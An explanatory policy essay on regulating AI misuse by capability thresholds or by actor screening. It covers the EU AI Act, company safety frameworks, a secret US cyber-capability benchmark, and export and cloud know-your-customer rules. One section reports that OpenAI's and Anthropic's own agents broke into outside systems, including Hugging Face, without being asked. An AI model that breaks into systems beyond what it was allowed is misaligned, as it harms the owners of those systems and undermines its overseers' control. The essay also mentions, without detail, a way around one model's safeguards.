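# Regulating AI by what systems can do versus by who is expected to misuse them

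## What the two kinds of rule are and where they apply

People misuse artificial intelligence when they use it to cause harm on purpose, for example to break into computer networks, defraud large numbers of people or design a poison. Governments and AI companies write two kinds of rule against this. Some rules depend on what a system can do, no matter who has it, while others depend on the person or organisation using it. Researchers and officials disagree about which kind to rely on more. The disagreement gained practical importance in 2026, when AI models became so good at breaking into software that someone had to decide who could have access to them.

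On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly any human. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes some of the flaws it found, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In Linux, the model chained several flaws together, unaided, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control. Anthropic kept the model off general sale but gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By 22 May, Anthropic reported, the company and about 50 partners had used the model for defence, finding over ten thousand serious flaws.

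Suppose legislators had anticipated such a model and had written a rule based on capability. Once tests showed that the model could produce working attacks, the developer would have had to add safeguards or delay release, whether its first customer was a hospital or a ransomware gang. Under a rule based on the actor, the test results would have mattered much less. The developer would have had to distinguish the hospital's security team from the gang and give only the team access. Each approach has an obvious weakness. A filter added to comply with the capability rule would block attack code for the hospital's own testers too, and under the actor rule a gang member with a stolen hospital login would get full access to the model.

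### Capability rules, actor rules and use rules

A capability rule imposes duties based on what a system can do, regardless of who holds or uses it. The duties begin at a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. Because ability is hard to measure, legislators often set a compute threshold instead, based on the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). The EU's AI Act uses both kinds of threshold, regardless of who a model's customers are. Under *Article 51* (European Commission, consolidated text), a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it has them once training passes 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact, and can move the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

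Whether an actor rule applies depends on who the user, customer or owner is, or what they are likely to do. Actor rules take three forms, each requiring different information.

Exclusion by category bars a whole class without examining its members. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) barred any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places Anthropic does not serve, such as China. The rule applies wherever the organisation is located and whatever its staff intend, because the stated worry is that the law in those places can compel a company to share data or help the intelligence services. Exclusion by nationality works the same way, as do government lists of named organisations such as the US Entity List, which restricts exports to the foreign organisations on it.

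Screening assesses users individually. Its basic tool is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, where a provider verifies a customer's identity, ownership and stated purpose before and during service. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) suggest comparing users with lists of known scammers and potential terrorists. They also suggest that providers monitor what users do, and investigate or cut off users who repeatedly produce suspicious material.

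Punishment comes after the act and does not restrict honest users. In the United States, as Anderljung and Hazell note, breaking into a computer network can bring up to ten years in prison, and the law often punishes failed attempts. But punishment requires a defendant the courts can reach. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, point out that foreign adversaries and anonymous attackers are often out of reach, and that the certainty of getting caught deters people far more than the severity of the sentence.

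A use rule differs from both kinds because it depends on the purpose for which someone deploys a system. The main example is the AI Act's "high-risk" class. According to the European Commission, classification depends on the "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider states in its documentation. A model inside a product for sorting job applications can be high-risk while the same model inside a spelling checker is not. After this summer's amendments, the duties for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III start on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Use rules do little about deliberate misuse, because providers don't list criminal uses in their documentation.

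Outright bans are stricter. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. This ban is on the Act's list of forbidden practices, but it is close to a capability rule because it covers systems based on what they produce.

### From chip to harm

Rules can apply at several points between the chip factory and the victim. Curl and Rozenshtein count seven groups, from chip makers to end users, including data suppliers and the platforms where people buy goods or spread content. A shorter chain is enough for deliberate misuse.

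| Stage | Where a capability rule can act | Where an actor rule can act |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Controls on chips above a set performance | Licences that depend on the buyer or the country |
| Cloud provider | Reports or licences for training runs above a compute threshold | Identity checks on whoever rents the machines |
| Developer | Tests, safeguards, delayed release | Limits on which staff may work with the model |
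| Hosted model | Filters on every account | Exclusion, screening, closing of accounts |
| Downloadable weights | Only before release | Almost only punishment |
| User and harm | Nothing left to restrict in the model | Prosecution; checks on buyers of dangerous materials |

Rules are easiest to enforce at the top of the AI supply chain, where a few companies dominate. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, Nvidia has 80–95% of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML supplies all the machines that print the finest circuits. Rules there are also the least selective, since a limit on chips constrains climate modelling as much as weapons work. Cloud providers know more about their customers and can cut one off in real time, but a rule for either chips or cloud services is based on the assumption that dangerous AI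 needs a lot of computation.

A dangerous model does not always need much computing power. In 2021 two researchers took a drug-discovery model that penalised toxic molecules and changed it to reward toxicity. Anderljung and Hazell recount that the model, running on a 2015 MacBook, took a few hours to list more than 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. No compute threshold now in force would have covered that model. To make a weapon from the list, someone would still have had to obtain the ingredients and synthesise a toxin, and Anderljung and Hazell think controls at that stage probably matter more than controls on the model.

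The chain after the developer differs between hosted and open-weight models. With a hosted model, users send requests to the company's servers, so the company can close accounts, tighten filters and give logs to the police. With an open-weight model, users download the parameters and run their own copy. People could switch off the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code. Anderljung and Hazell stress in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that a developer cannot take back such a release, even if serious harm starts to appear. Of the three actor rules, screening loses nearly all its force once the weights are public, and exclusion loses most of it. A capability rule still works on an open-weight model, but only until release.

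### A simple expression for expected harm

Some arithmetic helps to show what each rule changes. Let N be the number of people with access to a model and p the share of them who intend harm and attempt it. Let s₁ be the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model, s₀ the chance that it would have succeeded with the tools the attacker had anyway, and D the damage from one success. The harm that the model adds is then, on average:

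H = N × p × (s₁ − s₀) × D

The part in brackets is the uplift. To use invented numbers, if a million people have access and one in 100,000 means harm, there are ten attackers. Suppose 2% of attempts succeed without the model and 12% with it. The extra 10 percentage points across ten attackers come to one additional successful attack. If an attack costs $50 million, H is $50 million.

A capability rule mostly lowers s₁. If it forces the developer to add filters that bring success with the model down to 4%, H falls to $10 million. If it stops general release, it lowers N instead. With access limited to 10,000 people, and attackers as common among them as before, H is $0.5 million. Screening lowers p. If checks turn away eight of the ten attackers and, by mistake, 1% of the honest users, H is again $10 million. Exclusion by category lowers N, and also lowers p if the excluded group contains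 a higher share of attackers than average. The threat of punishment lowers p.

Limiting the model to 10,000 people shuts out about 990,000 honest users to avoid $49.5 million of harm, so it is worthwhile only if the model is worth less than about $50 to each of them. The screening shuts out about 10,000 to avoid $40 million, so it is worthwhile if the model is worth up to about $4,000 to each. Anderljung and Hazell call this balance between preventing misuse and preserving ordinary use the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They would judge a measure by how harmful the misuses are relative to the value of the ordinary uses, multiplied by how much more the measure reduces misuse than ordinary use. Screening does much better on these invented numbers, but they assume it catches eight attackers in ten, and whether anyone can do that is strongly disputed. If one successful attack caused $50 billion of harm,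 the same screening would still leave $10 billion of expected harm.

None of these measures lowers s₀, which rises whenever another developer releases a comparable model. A rule that binds only one company therefore achieves less as its competitors catch up.

The expression also leaves out a good deal, including differences between attackers. With the same ten attackers, average uplift of ten points and average damage of $50 million, nine could be amateurs who would each do $5 million of damage and one a professional who would do $455 million. If the amateurs gain 11 points each and the professional gains one, H is $9.5 million. If the amateurs gain one point each and the professional gains 91, H is about $414 million, even though the averages are the same. A usable estimate therefore requires adding up the harm group by group, which is why *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*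 (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) builds separate models for different combinations of attacker, target and method.

The terms also move together. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack with and without AI, using estimates from security experts and from language models playing the part of experts. It splits the risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. The AI of 2025 raised the total risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and all four factors contributed to the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and the models they studied predate Mythos. The pattern is still plausible, because making attacks easier also leads more people to try them and lets attackers go after bigger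 targets. If so, a filter that lowers s₁ also lowers p, and nobody can neatly divide the credit for the reduced risk between a capability rule and an actor rule.

### Most real rules mix the two

Most rules combine a capability test with an actor test. Article 51 is close to a pure capability rule, and Anthropic's ownership ban is close to a pure actor rule, since it covers the company's weakest models as well as its strongest. American controls on AI chips, by contrast, depend on both the chip's performance and its destination. As Curl and Rozenshtein describe them, the cloud checks that US presidents ordered in 2021 and 2023 would have required providers to tell the government when foreign customers used computing power above a threshold. Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview before choosing who could use it, and has since sorted security professionals into three access tiers.

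The US government combined the tests differently in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials seemed to be worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. That concern was about capability, but the order restricted access by nationality. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both models off for all its customers. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

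Almost everyone in this debate, then, would use both tests, but they disagree about which should come first and which should count for more. If capability comes first, customers don't have to prove anything about themselves until a model crosses the threshold, but if evaluations miss a dangerous ability, nobody is checking the customers either. Putting the actor first denies people in the wrong category access even to harmless models, while an attacker whose documents raise no concerns can still get the strongest model on sale.

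## The case for rules triggered by what a model can do

Supporters of capability-based rules argue first that companies know little about their users. The provider of a hosted model sees a name, a payment card and the user's requests. A request for a way into a hospital's patient records looks the same whether it comes from a security tester the hospital hired or from an extortionist, and the tester may turn to extortion after losing the job. Lists of known offenders leave out anyone planning a first attack. A thief who steals a vetted customer's password looks to the provider like that customer.

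A model is easier to examine than a person. Its developer can test it before release, repeat the same test many times, and use one set of results no matter how many customers sign up. Researchers disagree about how reliable the tests are, but the tests can be run before any harm occurs, whereas the first good evidence of a person's intentions is often the attack itself. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that older high-risk industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents. They doubt that AI developers can do the same, because some possible accidents, such as an AI-assisted biological weapon, could be irreversible or global.

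### Break-ins with no malicious user

Events in the summer of 2026 gave this side a new argument. OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic then confirmed its models had broken into outside systems three times. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's models took part in an autonomous attack weeks before the company made that model's family, GPT-5.6, available for government work.

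Nobody had asked for these break-ins. Customer checks would not have caught them, because the companies were running their own agents. The incidents provide little evidence about how often criminals get past identity checks, but they show that a model able to break into networks can cause damage even when everyone using it is honest. A rule triggered only by malicious users does not cover that case.

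They are also evidence against capability rules that apply only from release. Federal officials worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July, according to Forlini. Reviewing the version customers will get does little to contain the agents a developer runs on its own machines, so a capability rule must also cover use inside the company.

### From threat model to release decision

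The most detailed capability rules are those companies wrote for themselves. By 2025 twelve developers had published safety frameworks describing how they would handle catastrophic risks. The frameworks start with a threat model, then set out a threshold, a test and a set of safeguards, and end with a decision about release.

A threat model describes who might do the harm, by what route, and where they currently get stuck. For example, someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology who wants to spread a known pathogen would have to obtain a strain, grow it, keep it alive and release it. If most such people fail in the laboratory, a model that can only recite textbook facts adds little danger, while one that can work out why a culture died adds a lot.

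A capability threshold marks the ability that would get people past an obstacle to causing severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" by identifying the minimum ability a model would need to play a part in such harm. Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". It reaches the "High" level for cyber if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers. Claude Mythos Preview would easily have met the second of these cyber conditions.

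OpenAI's biological threshold counts only the help a model gives beyond what 2021 tools could provide, so it measures uplift with s₀ in the earlier expression fixed at its 2021 value. If a company instead compares its new model with whatever rivals already sell, each release raises s₀ and makes the next one look harmless. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors. They warn that this could lower standards across the industry.

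Evaluators then test the model. In biology, they may compare volunteers who have the model with volunteers who have only a search engine. In cyber security, they can put the model in a copy of a real network and record how far it gets. Because abilities can appear unexpectedly, Stelling and colleagues want thresholds set a safe margin below the dangerous level.

Stelling and colleagues describe the link between thresholds and safeguards as "if-then". Once a measure of risk reaches a stated level, a measure of protection must reach a matching level. In a hypothetical example, if novices with the model complete twice as many steps of a laboratory protocol as novices without it, the filters must stop 99% of test attempts to get that help. Filters and monitoring protect against misuse by customers, and information security protects against theft of the model and against the model copying itself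 out. Under this approach, a developer that cannot reach the required level of protection should pause development or deployment until it can.

Anthropic applied a capability threshold under uncertainty in May 2025. Its policy at the time set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule that out, so it released the model with the stronger protections. The same policy had no formal threshold for hacking, only a commitment to keep studying it, and within a year Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale because of its hacking ability. A framework of this kind covers the dangers its writers thought of, and Stelling and colleagues scored most of the twelve companies near zero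 on plans for finding unknown ones.

Their other scores are not much better. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used phrases such as "may consider" about major decisions like a pause. The comparison is harsh, since those industries have had decades of practice, and it covers documents rather than conduct. But a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so much of the vagueness was avoidable. The main reason for putting thresholds into law is that many frameworks state fairly clearly what would trigger action but let the company that wants to sell the model decide later what the action will be.

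### Thresholds in law

Legislators mostly use compute to decide which developers have duties, and leave the finer thresholds to someone else.

| Rule | Trigger | Who can tell whether a model qualifies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption at 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | The developer, from its own training records, unless the Commission designates the model | Binding |
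| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | The developer | Binding since January 2026 |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Classified test of cyber ability | The National Security Agency | Voluntary and unpublished |
| China's draft Announcement No. 48 | 10^26 FLOP, two trillion parameters or a place in the global top ten | The developer for the first two, while the third depends on its rivals | Draft; comments closed on 15 November 2026 |

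In the EU, a developer whose model passes the compute threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If that fails, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. The Act leaves the detail to a Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code, and that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. European law therefore uses compute to select models, then requires their developers to set capability thresholds under supervision.

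California's threshold is ten times higher, and its supervision is lighter. Large developers must publish a framework that covers even models they use only internally, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. The agent break-ins make the coverage of internal models more valuable than it probably looked when the governor signed the law in September 2025. But each company writes the framework the state will judge it by, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. This gives developers who are worried about fines a reason to make few commitments and word them vaguely.

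The revenue test in SB 53 spares small firms the paperwork. Although it depends on who the developer is, it does not make the law an actor rule in the sense used here, because it is unrelated to who might misuse the model.

China's draft has three alternative triggers. None depends on a buyer's nationality, which is consistent with the ministry's statement that the draft targets no country. Two of the triggers are fixed numbers that efficient developers may learn to stay under. The third is a ranking, which will not become outdated in the same way because it moves with the field. But it measures a model's position among its rivals rather than its danger, since a model that drops from ninth place to eleventh is just as useful to an attacker as before.

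### The American order and its secret threshold

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* comes closest to testing dangerous ability itself. It gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The order would not cover a model that could design a pathogen but not break into a computer.

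Taking part is voluntary. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although Forlini and others describe them as coming before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. President Trump pulled it hours before a signing ceremony in May over concerns that it would slow American firms competing with China, according to the law and policy site Just Security. The version he signed in June adds a statement that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

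Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified benchmark with the EU's public criteria. Secrecy has a plausible purpose, since developers can train a model to do well or badly on a test they have seen, and a published list of the most worrying attack skills would interest attackers. But developers may not know in advance whether their models meet a classified threshold, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out. To get most of the benefits of both secrecy and openness, Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials keep the detailed tests classified but publish a rough screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers at least know whether to expect a review.

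The administration more or less met its deadline but did not make the framework public. An official said on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day, government staff reviewed it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Only participants would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order had classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. Asked about that, a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

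Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. That fits the limits of any rule on open weights, but it leaves the strongest Chinese open models outside the scheme. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director said in late August that it wanted access to "all" models and did not name the companies taking part. If the agency got that access, the threshold would no longer determine which models the government examines, only what happens to them afterwards.

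Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit over the missing details. A coalition of groups from left and right called for publication, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders could not tell which models it covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

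Observers disagree about how voluntary the scheme is. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called "bad news". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the export controls made the request to OpenAI hard to refuse. The Center is a persistent critic of the administration, but OpenAI's own statement confirms the request. However, companies had reasons to cooperate even without a threat. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advised clients that they might lose government contracts or a place among the trusted partners if they stayed out.

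This example is awkward for supporters of capability rules, because much of the appeal of a capability threshold is that it applies in the same way whoever made the model. When the level is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials held a model back for its abilities or for its maker's politics. The Center gives the example of a president who gives one party's national committee early access to a model and denies it to the other's. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from AI developers, assess the evaluations, and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. Neither change would require disclosing the classified tests.

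Congress could also require testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists a bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a draft bill on transparency and security testing. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reported that in October Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing.

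### The burden on honest users

The main objection to all these rules is that they restrict everyone in order to stop a few. When OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, millions of people with no interest in hacking had to wait 13 days, as did criminals. The company said that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", and RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits slow American firms and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. Starks's *National cyber director* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has also warned against overregulation and prefers collaboration with industry. Safeguards that stay on after release also refuse some legitimate requests every day.

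Defenders of capability rules reply that the burden falls on many people but is small for each. Thresholds apply to a handful of the strongest models, and the resulting filters cover a few subjects that most people never ask about. Identity checks are a burden too, including for honest people who lack the right papers or would rather not hand them over. In the earlier invented example, a filter cut expected harm from $50 million to $10 million among a million users. That filter is worth having if it costs the average user less than $40. If a successful attack did $50 billion of damage instead of $50 million, the limit would be $40,000 each, far more than any filter costs a user. This is why the companies' thresholds concern severe harm. For petty fraud, the cost to users is often greater than the harm prevented.

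The reply is weaker when a small group of users bears most of the burden. Suppose a filter on attack code costs 990,000 of the million users $5 each, but costs the other 10,000, who are professional security testers, $5,000 each because it blocks their daily work. The total is about $55 million, more than the $40 million of harm avoided. Exempting the testers would cut the cost to about $5 million and make the filter worthwhile again, but the developer would need a way to identify them.

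## The case for rules triggered by who is using it

Supporters of actor rules start by arguing that professional security testers and ransomware gangs want the same ability from a model, because both need to find a hole in a hospital's software before they can fix it or break in. If Anthropic had trained that ability out of Claude Mythos Preview, the flaws that the company and its partners found would still have been there for someone else to find.

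Capability rules take little away from legitimate users when the harmful ability can be cleanly separated from the useful one. Anderljung and Hazell recount that OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for DALL-E 2, an early image generator. People who wanted other kinds of pictures presumably lost little. Legitimate users lose much more in computer security, where the harmful and useful abilities are often identical, and in some kinds of fraud. A language model that can write a convincing fake message from a bank can also help a mail filter recognise one.

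Supporters also point out that very few users mean harm, so a provider that can find those few can leave nearly everyone else alone. Whether providers can find them is disputed, but supporters see that as the problem to work on.

### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

How a measure fares on the Misuse-Use Tradeoff depends partly on which stage it targets in what Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse Chain. To do harm with AI, someone first needs the capabilities, meaning the model and whatever else the plan requires, such as chemicals or realistic social media accounts. The misuse then harms people by some route, and afterwards others can respond. In a phishing campaign, limiting chips, filtering the model or closing an account targets the first stage, a mail filter that catches the messages targets the second, and prosecution targets the third.

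A measure that acts earlier tends to block more legitimate use, because there is less evidence at that point to distinguish it from misuse. The police arrest people who have already sent fraudulent messages, while a mail filter stops messages that look fraudulent, including a few honest ones. A model that refuses to write persuasive emails refuses them to every charity and sales team that uses it, and a shortage of chips affects people who never write emails at all. Early AI filters could be crude even on harmless subjects. When Anderljung and Hazell were writing, DALL-E 2 refused to draw "Joe Biden announcing his campaign, wearing a funny hat".

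Anderljung and Hazell still support some restrictions at the first stage, on three conditions: other measures are not enough, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene. The first two hold most clearly for something like a biological weapon, since arresting the culprit does not reverse the harm of an epidemic. Actor rules mainly help meet the third. Like a limit on chips, a check on users applies before any harm occurs, but it can also target particular people, as prosecution does. They class such checks as restrictions on capabilities, since refusing someone a model also denies them its abilities. Their argument therefore supports actor rules as a way to narrow restrictions, but gives no reason to leave the models themselves unrestricted.

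### Customer checks for computing power

In 2023, American cloud companies did not have to verify who was renting their AI chips. A Chinese company that could not buy the most advanced chips could rent time on them instead. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed borrowing the know-your-customer check from banks to close this gap and give the government a better view of who was building the strongest models.

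In a check of this kind, the provider first establishes who the customer is. For a company, that means collecting its registration papers and the names of the people who run it. The provider then looks for the beneficial owner, the person or organisation that ultimately owns or controls the customer, because a new firm with clean papers may belong to a firm on a government blacklist. The provider also asks what the customer wants the machines for.

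Customers can lie in answering all of these questions, but a cloud provider knows how much computing each customer has used without relying on their answers, because it bills by the chip-hour (one chip running for one hour). Egan and Heim note that the provider can convert chip-hours into total operations, the unit of compute thresholds.

Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and a training run keeps it 40% busy. It then completes about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. The EU presumes systemic risk at 10^25 operations, which would take about 7 million chip-hours. A customer renting 2,000 chips around the clock would reach that total in about 145 days. A provider that set a warning at half that total would notice after about 72 days, and could then ask why a customer who had described a two-week experiment was still training.

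Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the government would set the threshold and revise it as training became more efficient. Providers would keep records, watch for fraud and report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile, and the government could make them refuse service. A customer might stay under the threshold by splitting the work between two providers, so Egan and Heim want providers to cooperate with each other and with the government. Their scheme would still miss small models such as the toxin designer that ran on a laptop.

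Egan and Heim also think renting out chips is easier to control than selling them. Once a chip has left the country, the US government cannot take it back or control what its owner does with it, whereas a provider can cut off a customer's access to a rented chip at any time. Partly for that reason, they opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers using American cloud services. They expected American companies to lose business under a ban while China built its own capacity or found access elsewhere.

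### The cloud proposal of 2024

The US Commerce Department proposed a version of these checks in January 2024. According to the law firm Blank Rome, the proposal would require cloud providers and their foreign resellers to identify their customers, and would let the department restrict access for certain foreigners or for people in certain places. It would also require providers to report any foreigner they knew to be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks, so the reporting duty depended on both the customer and the model. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that other industries already ran such checks to deal with fraud, theft and terrorism.

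The proposal covered far more than AI. Slack, Duffy and colleagues warned clients in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the proposal's definition of a cloud service included proxy services, the networks that deliver web pages quickly and the services that look up web addresses. Many companies with no AI business would have had to check customers' passports or company papers. An actor rule meant to spare honest users can still impose a lot of paperwork on them, because the provider has to check every customer to find the few who might misuse the service.

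The department seems never to have finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted. In January 2026 the US government brought customer checks back as a condition of exporting chips to China, which it could already block by refusing a licence. The new rule, published in the Federal Register, requires the recipient to run "rigorous" checks that keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

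### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Since November 2023, according to a briefing on Mondaq, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to companies with headquarters in China or any other country under a US arms embargo, and to those companies' subsidiaries abroad. But the bureau had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over the internet fell outside the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company's Singapore office therefore needed a licence to buy a thousand chips but could rent them from a nearby data centre without one.

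The new rule is an end-use control, which requires a licence because of what an item will be used for. An exporter now needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. The rule defines that use by who the data centre's customers are, so in practice it is an actor rule.

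In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, as well as certainty. Officials can infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids finding out, so an exporter cannot protect itself by never asking who a data centre's customers are. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* describes much the same standard in the 2024 cloud proposal.

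"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives about 15,800 TPP, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of full speed, that many chips would take a little over a year to reach 10^25 operations. The count covers one data centre or several "linked" ones, which share work and data over a network and act as a single site. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to work out whether the rule treats them as one.

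The customer test depends on where a company has its headquarters and, for a subsidiary, where the company at the top of its ownership chain has its headquarters, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the test by registering an office in Dublin. Data centres and exporters must also investigate customers for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries, which is a broader duty than the test for a licence. The investigation should reveal a Chinese investor's 20% stake, but that stake alone does not make the customer a Chinese company.

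The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what an online shop or social network shows each visitor, because it does not think they pose the same threat. It also now requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will pass the chips on. American companies operating in those countries are exempt as long as the government receives monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

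To see how the tests fit together, suppose a server maker is about to ship 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Finland, which has promised 1,000 of them to a robotics start-up registered in Ireland. A holding company in the Cayman Islands owns the start-up, and a manufacturer in Shenzhen owns the holding company. The rule covers chips as powerful as the H100. The start-up's 1,000 chips total 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold, and its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

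Whether the server maker needs a licence now depends on what it knows. If its sales team has seen the ownership chart, it needs one. If the team has noticed that the start-up pays its bills from a bank in Shenzhen and has decided not to ask why, the bureau can probably treat that as knowledge. But if the start-up's forged papers would fool a careful investigator, the server maker has no knowledge and can ship the chips without a licence. If it does apply for a licence, officials will review the case individually and may approve it.

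Small changes to the facts lead to different results.

| Change to the example | Does anyone need a licence? |
|---|---|
| The start-up rents 700 chips | No; 11.1 million TPP is under the threshold |
| The start-up only ranks products for an online shop | No; recommender systems are exempt |
| The parent company is in Paris | No |
| The parent company is in Paris and the data centre is in Malaysia | Yes, because of the destination, unless the chips are going to an American company and the reports are filed |
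| A Finnish customer uses the chips for a year, then the data centre rents them to the start-up | Yes, for the change of use |
| The data centre already served the start-up before the rule came out | Yes, by 17 February 2027, if it wants to continue |

The rule is aimed at rival states, so it would not stop the company with a parent in Paris from renting the chips, even if it were planning a ransomware campaign. The bureau's worries include weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, on keeping chips "out of ill-intentioned hands". Yet the exporter has to find out where a company has its headquarters, which is usually on public record, rather than judge anyone's intentions.

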